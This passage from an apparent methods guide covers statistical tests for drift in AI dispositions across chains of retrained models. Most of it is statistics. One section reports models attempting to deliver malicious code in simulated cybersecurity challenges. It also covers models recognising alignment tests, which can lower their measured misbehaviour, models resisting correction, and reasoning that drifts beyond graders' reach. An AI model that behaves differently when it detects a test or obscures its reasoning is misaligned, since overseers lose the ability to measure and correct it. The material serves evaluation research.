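The four terms measure changes in meaning, the distribution of recent answers, format and vocabulary. None of them can be negative, so the index doesn't show the direction of a change. An answer that doubles in length gets the maximum score for change in length, whether the extra text is deferential or defiant. In tests on 189 coding, maths and truthfulness tasks, the index averaged between 0.32 and 0.35, below the alarm threshold of 0.44. But the "improvement cycles" in these tests were prompts to revise an answer, with no retraining, so the results are weak evidence about chains of trained models.

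A distance also grows when chains scatter without drifting in a common direction. The table shows the average results a team would find over many chains if each followed a random walk with a standard deviation of 3 points per generation.

| Generation | Average signed change | Average distance from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 7.6 |

A team that plotted only the distance would see a steady rise and might report directional drift. Distances are still useful for screening, since they can reveal a change in something nobody thought to score.

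### When the score moves but the disposition doesn't

To distinguish resistance from a loss of coherence or ability, the team can pair each correction with a harmless instruction of similar difficulty. If resistance rises from 20% to 26% while failures on the harmless instructions rise from 2% to 8%, a loss of coherence or ability could explain the whole increase.

The team should also count incoherent and missing answers in every generation. Kaplan's unmodified Qwen almost never used up its token budget before answering. After fine-tuning on correct medical advice, it did so at least once on 30% of the questions. Discarding these unusable answers can bias the score, especially if coherence falls as a trait grows, as it usually did in Roe and colleagues' chains. It is safer to calculate the score twice, counting every unusable answer first as resistance and then as compliance. If the trend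 appears in both scores, the unusable answers aren't causing it.

Scores can also depend on the system prompt, as in the owl chains, where an empty prompt hid the preference almost completely. The team should test every generation with the prompt used in training, with an empty prompt and with an unrelated prompt. A trend that appears under only one of them may be a change in how the models respond to that prompt.

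Reasoning settings can matter just as much. When three quarters of the medical advice in the training data was harmful, Kaplan's model scored about 1 point below a control trained on correct advice with step-by-step reasoning on, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. With reasoning off, the same model scored 30 points below the control.

Test recognition is harder to deal with. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often models tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. The researchers could not confidently credit the lower rates to better alignment, because the newer Anthropic models considered the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

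Suppose each model in the chain resists correction 30% of the time when it does not recognise a test and 10% of the time when it does. If recognition grows from 10% to 60% of prompts along the chain, the measured score falls from 28% to 18%, even though behaviour in each situation has not changed. Test recognition can also raise a measured score. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its tool calls were fabricated, and a model that treats its targets as simulated may attack them more readily.

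In every generation, the team should measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested, both by counting spontaneous mentions in its reasoning and by asking it afterwards what the task was for. The two measures can differ widely: Mythos 5 identified the alignment test in 45% of cases when asked, but raised the possibility unprompted in 2% of runs. The team can then compare the trend on obviously test-like prompts with the trend on prompts that resemble ordinary use. Recognition doesn't always distort the results. Kaplan's questions looked very much like tests, but the most test-like ones showed no more and no less drift than the others. If models recognise nearly every prompt as a test, though, the team may have no usable comparison left. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because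 the model so often mentioned being tested.

Finally, some graders read the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and the language of that reasoning can change. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* proves that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers does not limit how far the reasoning can depart from human language. Supervised training on a fixed dataset does limit it, but that limit is not guaranteed to hold across generations, because each generation trains on new text from its predecessor.

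The paper also describes a practical check in which outside models read progressively longer portions of a model's reasoning, without the original question, and predict its final answer. For small Llama and Gemma models trained on school maths problems, the predictions were worse after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. A Qwen model showed almost no difference, probably because it could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. None of the models had more than 1.5 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in larger ones.

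The same outside models should read the reasoning of every generation in a chain. If the outside models' guesses get worse, a fall in the number of suspicious passages may only mean that the grader can no longer follow the text. The team should therefore grade actions and final answers separately from the reasoning.

### Estimating measurement error

Even without these problems, the score will contain some measurement error, which the team can estimate by testing one unchanged model twice. In the invented example below, a model answers six prompts ten times each, and the table shows how many answers resist correction.

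| Prompt | Starting model, first run | Starting model, second run | Generation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| F | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Score | 20% | 20% | 30% |

The starting model scores 20% in both runs, but its count on each of the six prompts changes by one. These differences have a standard deviation of 1.1 answers. Dividing by √6 gives a standard error of 0.45 answers out of ten, or 4.5 percentage points. Generation 5 scores 10 points higher than the first run, which is more than two standard errors.

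But most of that rise comes from prompt F. The differences between generation 5 and the first run are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 5, with a standard deviation of 2 answers and a standard error of 8.2 points. By this calculation, the rise is only 1.2 standard errors. Generation 5 probably does behave differently on prompt F, but there is little evidence that it resists correction more in general.

The two standard errors measure different sources of noise. The repeated run uses the same prompts, so it captures only the randomness in the answers and the grading. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the randomness in answers prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Suppose two models each give the same answers every time they take a test, and one gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right while the other gets 52. Rerunning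 the test would give the same scores, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse the models' order.

To account for both kinds of noise, the team should treat each prompt as one observation, however many answers it has, because treating repeated answers as independent understates the error. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can do this by resampling whole questions. The team should also count all paraphrases of a question as one observation. Kaplan wrote 30 questions per disposition in six wordings each and counted them as 30 observations, not 180. Kaplan also tested 40 model configurations twice with no change in between. The 95% intervals wrongly indicated a change in self-interest for two of the 40, the number expected by chance.

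Extra answers to the same prompts reduce only the prediction noise, while extra prompts reduce both kinds of noise. With 60 prompts that varied as much as the six in the example, the standard error would fall from 8.2 points to 2.6. Extra answers can still help a lot when prediction noise dominates, as Wang found it usually does in comparisons of two models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two models with scores near 50% typically have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging many answers to each problem lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

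Running more chains does not remove the data noise, because all the chains answer the same prompts. If prompt F is unusual, it can produce the same misleading rise in every chain.

### What activation probes add

Probes are most useful when something in the test setup hides the trait. One of Kaplan's models was trained on data that was three-quarters harmful advice, and another on harmful advice alone. The probe reading for power-seeking moved 71% as far in the first model as in the second, but the first model's answers after reasoning hardly changed. Probe readings and behaviour differed in a similar way in the owl chains. However, when reasoning was switched off, the answers from Kaplan's first model showed much the same change as the probe, so teams without access to a model's internal activity can sometimes find hidden drift by varying the test settings.

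A probe's reading can also shift for reasons unrelated to its trait. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice shifted Kaplan's power-seeking reading about twice as far as harmful content then shifted it further, even though the model's behaviour became no worse. A chain study that uses probes therefore needs a control chain with the same amount of training. It also needs repeated training runs to estimate the error. When Kaplan trained two models on the same data with different random seeds, their readings for some traits differed by as much as a fifth of the shift that fully harmful advice produced. Changing the sample of test prompts moved the readings by only 1% to 3%.

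A probe for a known trait can't rule out drift in another one. Let h[t] be the average internal activity of generation t on a fixed set of prompts, and let w be a direction of length 1 that represents the trait. The probe reading is

w · (h[t] − h[0])

If the activity shifts at right angles to w, the reading is zero, however large the shift. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are almost at right angles, so a probe along one would typically register less than 2% of a shift along the other. Directions for real traits overlap more than random ones, but a new disposition could still leave every existing probe's reading nearly unchanged.

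The length of the whole shift, |h[t] − h[0]|, can help detect such a change if it grows faster than in the control chains. But it is a distance, so the team would still need new prompts to find out which behaviour changed and in which direction.

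## Telling a trend from a random walk

The commonest mistake in analysing a chain is to plot its scores against the generation number, fit a straight line and test whether the slope differs from zero. That test assumes that each score scatters independently around the line, whereas in a chain a chance rise early on carries over into all the later scores. Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, gives the covariance for a random walk whose steps have variance σ²:

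Cov(z[s], z[t]) = σ² × min(s, t)

The scores of generations 5 and 10 therefore have a correlation of √(5/10), or 0.71, even if nothing pushes the chain in either direction.

A straight line fitted to scores from a random walk often has a statistically significant slope even when the walk has no drift. If the steps are normally distributed and the scores contain no measurement error, a line fitted to the starting model and five generations has a slope significant at the 5% level in about 36% of driftless walks. With ten generations, this rises to about 57%, and it continues to rise with more generations.

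Testing each model more thoroughly doesn't help distinguish a trend from a random walk. Suppose the starting model resists correction in 20% of 10,000 independent test answers, and its descendant five generations later does so in 26% of another 10,000. The difference is about ten standard errors, so the two models almost certainly differ. But with the step noise of 3 points assumed earlier, chains would differ by that much through chance alone. The whole chain is one observation of whether the procedure causes drift, so more answers would measure these two models more precisely without showing what a second chain would do.

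### One total change per chain

The basic analysis is simple. The team runs K chains with independent seeds and calculates each chain's total change, which is its final score minus its starting score. If the changes have mean D and standard deviation s, the test statistic is

t = D / (s/√K)

The team compares this statistic with a t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty in s. To test against control chains, the team replaces D with the difference between the two groups' means, and s/√K with the standard error of that difference. The test against zero shows whether the chains drift, but only the comparison with controls can show whether the trait or judge under test is responsible.

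The invented example below has six chains, all starting from a score of 20.

| Chain | Start | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 23 | 25 | 24 | 28 | 31 | +11 |
| B | 20 | 18 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 16 | −4 |
| C | 20 | 22 | 21 | 25 | 29 | 30 | +10 |
| D | 20 | 21 | 24 | 26 | 25 | 27 | +7 |
| E | 20 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 16 | 17 | −3 |
| F | 20 | 24 | 23 | 26 | 27 | 29 | +9 |

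Fitting a separate line to each of the six chains gives five significant slopes, four upward and one downward. A single line fitted to all 36 scores rises by 0.93 points per generation (p = 0.03). A team that did no further analysis would report directional drift.

The result is different when the test uses each chain's total change. These changes average 5 points with a standard deviation of 6.7, so the standard error is 2.7 and t is 1.8. With 5 degrees of freedom, p = 0.13. The chains may be drifting upward, but six chains are too few to establish it when they vary this much.

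The sign test uses only the direction of each change. If rises and falls are equally likely, the probability that six chains all move the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031. For five chains it is 0.06, so significance at the 5% level requires at least six chains. Four of these six chains rose, which gives p = 0.69.

The sign test makes no assumption about the size of the changes, but it can mislead when chance alone makes one direction more likely, as in the earlier Wright–Fisher example of a trait that starts at 30%. In a set of six such chains, all six would eventually lose the trait about 12% of the time.

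The intermediate generations add little to the evidence about direction. The average step in a chain is its total change divided by the number of generations, so the scores in between cancel out. They are still worth collecting because they can reveal a sudden jump or a plateau.

### Trend, random walk or stasis

Palaeontologists face a harder version of this problem, since they can't rerun the evolution of a fossil species. Gene Hunt (2006), in *Fitting and comparing models of phyletic evolution*, treats a fossil series as a sequence of random steps with two parameters. The mean step μ determines the direction, and the step variance σ² determines how erratic the series is. If two samples are T steps apart, the change between them is normally distributed with mean M and variance V:

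M = Tμ

V = Tσ² + e₁² + e₂²

Here e₁ and e₂ are the standard errors of the two measurements. The log-likelihood of an observed change Δz is

log L = −½ log(2πV) − (Δz − M)² / (2V)

*Supplemental Material for Hunt and Carrano (2010)* explains that the steps are independent even though the scores aren't, so a researcher can add up the log-likelihoods of successive changes. Measurement errors complicate this a little, because neighbouring changes share a measurement. In the trend model, μ can take any value, while in the unbiased random walk it is zero. In a third model, stasis, the scores scatter around a fixed level. Hunt compares the models by the Akaike information criterion, 2k − 2 log L, where k is the number of fitted parameters and a lower value is better.

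The 30 steps in the six-chain example have a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 2.2. If we ignore measurement error, the trend model beats the random walk by about 4 units, and a t test on the steps gives p = 0.02. This seems to contradict the test on total changes because the steps may not be independent. Independent steps of this size would give the chains' total changes a standard deviation of only 4.8 points, but the actual figure is 6.7. Chains that rose early tended to keep rising, while B and E tended to keep falling. With only six chains this could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the 30 steps contain less information than 30 independent steps would. The test on total changes doesn't depend on the steps being independent, so it is the safer main analysis.

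A chain can drift in one direction even if some of its steps go the other way. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026), which applies Hunt's framework to human evolution, notes that a weak, persistent push looks like noise over short intervals and like a trend over long ones. For example, with a push of 1.2 points per generation and step noise of 3 points, about a third of the steps go against the push.

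The rate of change also depends on which statistical model is right. In *Measuring rates of phenotypic evolution and the inseparability of tempo and mode*, Hunt points out that traditional evolutionary rates depend strongly on the length of the interval. In the earlier example of driftless chains with steps of 3 points, the average distance from the start is about 1.1 points per generation after five generations, but only about 0.5 after twenty. A figure for "points of drift per generation" from single chains may therefore mainly reflect how short the chains were.

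Ergon tested Hunt's method with ten samples per series. It usually estimated the mean step well, but when the measurement errors were as large as in real fossil data, its estimate of the step variance was negative in about 40% of 1,000 simulations. Researchers then have to set the variance to zero, which turns the model into a straight line plus measurement error. Ergon recommends generalised least squares, which fits a line while allowing for both the covariance of the random walk and the measurement errors. This still needs a value for the step variance, and setting it to zero when the true variance isn't zero produces the same overconfident line described at the start of this section. Two of Ergon's simulated series, each with a tiny upward push and large random steps, looked directional but in opposite directions.

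Experiments with models can avoid much of this difficulty. A team can estimate measurement error by retesting unchanged models. It can estimate step noise, the random change from one generation to the next, by comparing chains of models that differ only in their random seeds.

### The frequency increment test

Geneticists developed a related test for traits measured as shares. Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013), in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*, wanted to know whether a gene variant had spread because it was useful or by chance. In the Wright–Fisher process, chance moves a share more when it is near 50% than when it is near 0 or 100%. They therefore rescale each change in the share v:

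Y[i] = (v[i] − v[i−1]) / √(2 × v[i−1] × (1 − v[i−1]) × (t[i] − t[i−1]))

Without selection, the rescaled changes should be roughly normal with mean zero and equal variance. The frequency increment test is an ordinary t test of whether their mean is zero. It needs no estimate of the population size but needs at least three time points. For chain A in the example, it gives p = 0.06, compared with p = 0.003 for the slope of a fitted straight line.

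Feder and colleagues also describe a version that uses one change from each of several replicate measurements. If every chain starts from the same share and runs for the same number of generations, the denominator is the same for every chain, so this version is equivalent to the t test on total changes.

The test has little power when selection is very weak, and it also loses power when selection is very strong, because the variant takes over between the first few measurements and the later ones contain no information. Measurement error makes the test too conservative. An error that raises one score makes the change before it too large and the change after it too small. These errors mostly cancel in the mean, but they inflate the estimated variance. With five steps, step noise of 3 points and measurement error of 3 points, the estimated standard error would typically be about 2.3 points,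 compared with a true value of 1.6.

### Verbs that drifted and verbs that didn't

The best-known use of this test outside genetics is in the study of language. In *Evolutionary forces in language change* (2016), an early version of a 2017 *Nature* paper, Ahern, Newberry and colleagues applied it to 36 English verbs with two past-tense forms, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", in American texts from 1810 to 2009. They could reject chance as the explanation for only six verbs. Four of the six were moving towards the irregular form, although linguists generally expect irregular verbs to become regular. Chance was enough to explain the changing use of "burnt" and "burned".

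The paper also shows that a plot can mislead. A series simulated without selection fluctuates visibly from year to year, but grouping the years into longer periods makes it look like the smooth S-shaped curve that linguists have often taken as evidence of selection.

That grouping also affects the test. *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (Karjus, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) repeated the analysis with 13 ways of dividing the 200 years into periods. With most of them, the test found between three and seven significant verbs, so the broad conclusion held, but the verbs were not always the same. "Sneak" was significant with almost every division into variable-length periods but with none into fixed-length periods. Only four verbs were significant with most of the 13 divisions.

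In simulations, grouping generations into averages increased false positives. Averages of neighbouring generations in a random walk tend to keep moving in the same direction, which violates the test's assumption that steps are independent. In a long series, averaging the generations in pairs raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 9%. A team that smooths its scores to make a clearer plot should therefore run its tests on the unsmoothed scores.

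Karjus and colleagues raised other objections that matter for short chains. In one constructed example, a complete S-shaped change gave p = 0.02, but neither end was significant when tested alone. A series in which selection first favours one form and then the other looks like chance. Very rare forms can also produce spurious signals. The verb "tell" gave p = 0.12 in the original analysis, although "telled" occurred only four times in about the last hundred years. The original researchers had added one to every zero count to make the formula work, so the apparent changes mostly reflected how often writers used "told".

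### How chains of models differ from verbs and fossils

Some of these problems don't arise with AI models. A generation is a definite unit, so nobody has to choose how to group the data, and the team can rerun the whole sequence of generations with new random seeds. But other assumptions are less safe than in biology.

Both methods assume that steps are independent. Reusing a random seed across generations breaks this assumption, as does a training rule that extends the previous generation's change, which one of Roe and colleagues' preference experiments used. The frequency increment test also assumes a constant population size, but in a chain the number of usable examples can change between generations as the filter rejects more or fewer of them. Training noise also may not shrink near 0 and 100% in the way the formula assumes.

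An unbiased random walk may be the wrong model of chance variation in restarted chains. If training reproduces 80% of the previous generation's gap from the base model, and each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, the scores settle around a resting level instead of wandering ever further. Their standard deviation around that level is 3/√(1 − 0.8²), or 5 points, a pattern that resembles Hunt's stasis model. A chain with an installed trait will first fall towards the resting level, and both methods may classify that fall as a trend, so neither method can replace control chains or a second starting level.

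An unusual first step can also distort the average. For example, including the large initial drop in the owl chains would make the later steps look more directional than they were.

### When drift has many dimensions

So far, each model has had one score. Liu and Han analysed drift without choosing a single trait in advance, in a study of eight models that trained on a shared pool of text. In every generation, they ran 800 texts from each model through a fixed text encoder, a network that turns a text into a long list of numbers, and averaged the lists to get the model's position. A model's drift is the arrow from its starting position to its current one, which has a length and a direction.

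When every model wrote an equal share of the pool, all eight drifted in almost the same direction over five generations. The cosine between one model's drift and the average drift of the other seven averaged 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Common function words fell from 211 to 78 per thousand.

However, the eight models all trained on the same pool in every generation, so a chance change in the pool could have moved all of them together. They therefore don't count as eight independent replicates. Only two runs of this condition were independent, with different sampling seeds throughout.

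The difference between those two runs provides a noise floor, since they differed only by chance. After five generations, the average model was 83 units from its starting point but only 0.8 units from the same model in the other run. These units grow with the square of ordinary distance, so the runs ended about a tenth as far from each other as from where they began. Two random walks without drift would agree this closely only about 3% of the time if they moved along a single axis, and much less often in many dimensions. Two runs were enough to establish this drift because it was so large compared with the noise.

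The drift had a real direction, shared by all eight models, but it came from Liu and Han's sampling settings. These penalised words that a text had already used, and function words are the ones that texts repeat most. In one run without the penalties, the starting models wrote 302 function words per thousand, and the number rose in each of the next four generations.

Liu and Han also tested whether one dominant supplier changes the drift. They had Microsoft's Phi-2 write 28%, 50% or 90% of the pool. To compare conditions, they drew each model's path through the equal-share run and found the point on it nearest to the model's position in the new condition. Distance along the path measures delay, since the model is on the same route but further back, and distance from the path measures departure. A correction term accounts for bends in the path.

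| Phi-2's share of the pool | Separation from the equal-share run, in multiples of the noise floor | Delay as a percentage of delay plus departure, beyond the noise floor | Generations behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, first run | 5.0 | 54% | 0.8 |
| 50%, second run | 6.9 | 57% | 1.3 |
| 90%, first run | 31 | 72% | 2.7 |
| 90%, second run | 29 | 64% | 2.5 |

The two equal-share runs differed from each other mostly in departure, and some of that difference would count as steering by Phi-2 if the noise floor weren't subtracted. At 90%, both runs support the conclusion that Phi-2 mainly slowed the other models. At 50%, the two runs differed from each other more in delay than in departure, so Liu and Han don't treat the small majority for delay as established.

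A noise floor estimated from two runs is itself uncertain. For a single normally distributed score, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. Averaging over eight models and many dimensions should reduce this uncertainty, but by an unknown amount, because neither the models nor the dimensions are independent. The uncertainty is enough to cast doubt on an effect of twice the floor, but not on effects of 30 times the floor.

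Some of the conclusions depended on the encoder. With the main encoder, the distances among the eight models barely changed over five generations. With a second encoder, designed to compare meanings, they fell from 101 to 21 units, so the models seemed to converge strongly. With both encoders, the models moved in a common direction (the cosine was 0.89 with the second) and the 90% condition was well behind. But at 90%, the departures pointed towards Phi-2 more than towards any other model only with the main encoder. A study of dispositions should also repeat its analysis with a second encoder and give more weight to results that appear with both, or in a simple count such as the number of function words.

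### Near the ends of the scale, and on a plateau

A score near zero has more room to rise than to fall, so chance alone can raise the average. Suppose a model scores 2 and chance is equally likely to move the score up or down by 3 points, except that it can't go below zero. The next score is either 5 or 0, which averages 2.5. Control chains that start from the same score would show the same average rise, so comparing against them remains fair.

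A steady push also looks weaker near the ends. Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change*, use a model in which selection of strength s changes a share x to

g(x, s) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − x)/x) × e^(−s))

Selection of strength s adds s to the log-odds, log(x/(1 − x)), in every generation, where x is the trait's share. With s = 0.3, a share of 50% rises by 7.4 percentage points in one generation, while a share of 5% rises by only 1.6. The method of Guerrero Montero and colleagues also assigns separate probabilities to a trait disappearing and to its taking over completely. The normal approximation behind the frequency increment test can't do this, and it allows shares below 0% or above 100%. Guerrero Montero and colleagues found their approximation much more accurate than the normal one when shares are near 0%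 or 100% and when selection is strong.

Teams can analyse changes in log-odds instead of percentage points, but they should choose the scale before they see the results. A share that moves from 10% to either 5% or 15% with equal probability has no average change in percentage points, but its log-odds fall on average. Log-odds are undefined at 0% and 100%, and adding a small number to each count to avoid this can create false changes, as it did for "telled". Starting the chains nearer the middle of the scale avoids most of these problems.

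Drift can also level off. In Liu and Han's equal-share condition, function words fell by 133 per thousand in the first five generations and by only 4 in the next five. Extending a straight line from the first five generations would have predicted a negative number of function words by generation 10. The total change still shows the direction of drift, but an average rate would be misleading.

More detailed models can describe the levelling. *Gradual or pulsed evolution* (Hunt, 2008) found that a single pulse of increase followed by an unbiased random walk best explained one fossil series. MindTheGap's *Trait Evolution*, a workshop exercise on fossil data, fits nine models to a series of 21 samples. The trend beats the unbiased random walk by only 1.2 units of Akaike's criterion, corrected for small samples, while three models that include a change partway through beat the trend by 9 to 12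 units. Comparing only the trend and the random walk would have missed these better explanations. Five generations are too few to fit such models reliably, but with ten, a team can calculate each chain's change over the first five and last five generations separately and test the two averages.

### Chains that share a starting model

Chains that descend from the same starting model aren't fully independent, even if their seeds are. Suppose that A, C, D and F in the example descend from one starting model and B and E from another. The first group rose by 9.3 points on average and the second fell by 3.5. The obvious interpretation is that the two starting models differ. To generalise to other starting models, the team would have to average the chains from each starting model and treat each average as a single observation, which would leave it with only two observations.

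Branching later in the chain makes this worse. Hunt and Carrano explain that the covariance between two related lineages equals the step variance times the length of their shared history. If a team trains three generations once and then branches into six chains for two more generations, all six contain the same three random steps, so their close agreement would mostly reflect that shared history.

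The chains can also share a measurement error. If the starting model's true score is 22 but the test gives 20, every total change is 2 points too high. Testing the starting model more thoroughly reduces this error, but running more chains doesn't. The error cancels in a comparison with control chains from the same model.

### Many traits and late choices

A team that tests 20 independent traits at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one false trend. In the verb study, Ahern and colleagues tested 36 verbs and found six with p below 0.05. If all 36 were changing by chance, about 1.8 would still be expected to fall below that threshold, which is 30% of the six. At the looser threshold of 0.2, they found 16 verbs, but chance alone would produce about 7, so they put the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false, at 45% for that group.

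The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of traits, so 20 traits would each need p below 0.0025. With a sign test, six chains can't reach that even if they all agree, and ten chains that all agree barely reach it. Teams with few chains should therefore name one or two main traits in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

A team also needs to choose the direction it is testing for in advance. If it predicted a rise and all six chains rise, the one-sided p-value is 0.016. If it would also have reported a fall, the correct value is the two-sided 0.031. The team needs to choose the final generation in advance too, because a trait can rise and then fall, as compositional structure did in Guo and colleagues' chains.

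When data has many dimensions, a team can easily choose the direction after seeing the results and not notice. For example, it might average the drift vectors of its six chains and then check whether each chain moved along the average. It will almost certainly find that each one did, because each contributed to the average. Even six unrelated vectors of equal length each have a cosine of about 1/√6, or 0.41, with their own average. Liu and Han avoided this by comparing each model with the average of the other seven. For a clean test, a team can use half of its chains to find the direction and the other half to test for movement along it.

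## How many chains and generations a study needs

The six chains in the earlier example rose by an average of one point per generation, but a proper test was inconclusive about whether they were drifting. A team can avoid an inconclusive result by working out in advance how many chains it needs to detect the smallest drift it cares about. The calculation is short, but its inputs are harder to get because few researchers have measured how much a disposition varies between training runs that differ only in their random seed.

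### Deriving the number of chains

Suppose a disposition drifts by d points per generation on average. A team measures the first and last models of each chain and divides the total change by the number of generations, T. Three things make this figure vary between chains. The drift rate itself may differ from chain to chain, with a standard deviation of w. Step noise, with a standard deviation of s, adds a variance of s² in every generation, so it contributes Ts² to the total change and s²/T to the average change. The two measurements each have an error of m, and together they contribute 2m²/T². The variance of one chain's average change per generation is therefore

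V = w² + s²/T + 2m²/T²

The average over K chains has a standard error of √(V/K). To be significant at the two-sided 5% level, it has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a study to have 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the drift, the true drift has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.80 in all. Squaring 2.80 gives about 7.85, so

K = 7.85 × V / d²

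If the drift is 1 point per generation on a 100-point scale, with s = 4, m = 2 and w = 0.5, then V over ten generations is 0.25 + 1.60 + 0.08 = 1.93, and the team needs 16 chains. The t test must also estimate the noise from the same chains, which raises the number to 18. Over five generations, V is 3.77, and the team needs 30 chains, or 32 with the same correction.

Most of the variance comes from step noise. Perfect measurement would remove only the 0.08, about 4% of the variance, so a team with a decent test should add chains rather than test prompts. The size of the drift matters far more. Halving it to half a point per generation roughly quadruples the number of chains needed, from 16 to 61.

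A single chain would need about 126 generations to overcome step noise alone. Even then, the study would measure only that chain's drift rate, which may differ from the average across chains. With w = 0.5, about one chain in 40 would have a negative rate even though the average is +1.

### Long chains or many chains

Longer chains reduce the number of chains but not the amount of training. The table uses the same assumptions and includes the small-sample correction.

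| Generations per chain | Chains needed | Models to train |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83 | 166 |
| 5 | 32 | 160 |
| 10 | 18 | 180 |
| 20 | 11 | 220 |

The total hardly changes between two and ten generations. Short chains also finish sooner, because a team can run them in parallel. But they show only the start of any drift, so the team wouldn't notice if it leveled off or reversed after the third generation. Ten generations is a reasonable compromise if the team has the time.

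The formula assumes that every push adds to the last, as in a continued chain. In a restarted chain where each model reproduces 80% of its predecessor's gap from the base model, a push of 1 point per generation raises the score by only 4.5 points after ten generations, instead of 10. Noise from earlier generations also fades, but not enough to compensate, so the team needs 25 chains instead of 18 if the chains start at the base model's level. Doubling their length to 20 generations only reduces the number needed to 21, because by then the score has almost stopped rising.

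### Control arms and paired chains

Comparing drift under a particular judge with drift under random selection requires two groups of chains. Both groups add noise to the difference, so each needs about twice as many chains as before. Detecting a difference of 1 point per generation over ten generations takes 32 chains per group, or 64 in all.

Pairing can reduce this number. Each treated chain gets a control chain that shares its first model, its prompts and its random seeds, and the team analyses the difference within each pair. If r is the correlation between the two chains' changes, the difference has a variance of

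2V × (1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the study needs 18 pairs, or 36 chains. If r is zero, pairing saves nothing.

Sharing seeds may not produce much correlation. Once the two models differ, the same random numbers select different words, and the texts diverge. Identical seeds do not guarantee identical runs either. *Break Step* reports that rerunning a chain with the same seed changed its lexical diversity after three generations by up to 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that moving to another computing cluster changed it by up to 0.07. Sharing a first model is likely to help more, given how much Roe and colleagues' results depended on the first model. The team should estimate r from a few pilot pairs before relying on it.

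Careless seed sharing can also create false drift. In the sampling software that *Break Step* examined, giving one seed to a whole batch makes every request use the same random draws. Those draws favor some words, and training then makes these words more probable. If the next generation uses the same seed, the effect grows. In one StableLM model, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations with a shared seed, but stayed above 0.99 when every request had its own. Paired chains should therefore share a list of seeds, with a different seed for every request in every generation.

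### An error that more chains cannot remove

When all the chains share one starting model, and so share any error in its score, the variance of their average becomes

(w² + s²/T + m²/T²)/K + m²/T²

The last term does not shrink as K grows, and it doesn't show up in the spread between chains, so the t test doesn't account for it. Adding chains therefore makes a false positive more likely. With the numbers above, the test would give a significant result about 9% of the time with 18 driftless chains and about 26% of the time with 100, instead of 5%.

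Measuring the starting model more precisely takes little extra work, since it is only one model. Collecting 25 times as many answers from it cuts a 2-point error to 0.4 points, provided the error comes from randomness in the answers and not from the choice of prompts.

### Estimating the noise from a pilot

Step noise is the most important input, and a pilot can measure it. The team trains ten successors from one model, each with its own sampled data and training seed. The variance of their scores is s² + m². Retesting one unchanged model several times gives scores with variance m², and subtracting this from the first variance leaves s². If the ten scores have a standard deviation of 4.5 and m is 2, then s is √(20.25 − 4), or about 4.

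*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a similar procedure for comparing two methods. A researcher first runs about ten seeds to estimate the standard deviation of the paired difference, then chooses the smallest improvement worth detecting, and uses both to calculate how many seeds the comparison needs.

A value of 4 points is realistic for some behaviours. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two ordinary instruction datasets, using five seeds for each combination, and counted how many of 440 harmful requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters fulfilled 73% to 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Five scores with that range would typically have a standard deviation of about 4 points, although some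 of that spread comes from randomness in the answers. Repeated tests of one model also varied more after fine-tuning than before, so a team that retests only its starting model may underestimate m.

Accuracy scores can vary by similar amounts. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 across five seeds on one language-understanding task, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and the benchmark scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, but two similar scores and one low one look more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter.

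Other behaviours of the same three models varied by very different amounts. All three reasoned in Greek almost all the time, and their median reasoning length was between 132 and 152 words, but the share of answers that left out the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. A noise estimate for one disposition therefore can't be used for another. A pilot should also use the same kind of training data as the chains, because Fraser and colleagues found that models became much less harmful when they trained on answers generated by the original model instead of human-written ones.

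Small pilots give very uncertain estimates. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but calculate that the true value could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. With ten runs and an estimate of 4, the 95% interval is still 2.8 to 7.3. A cautious team could plan for a value in the upper part of that range. Assuming s = 5.2 instead of 4 increases the number of chains needed from 18 to 26.

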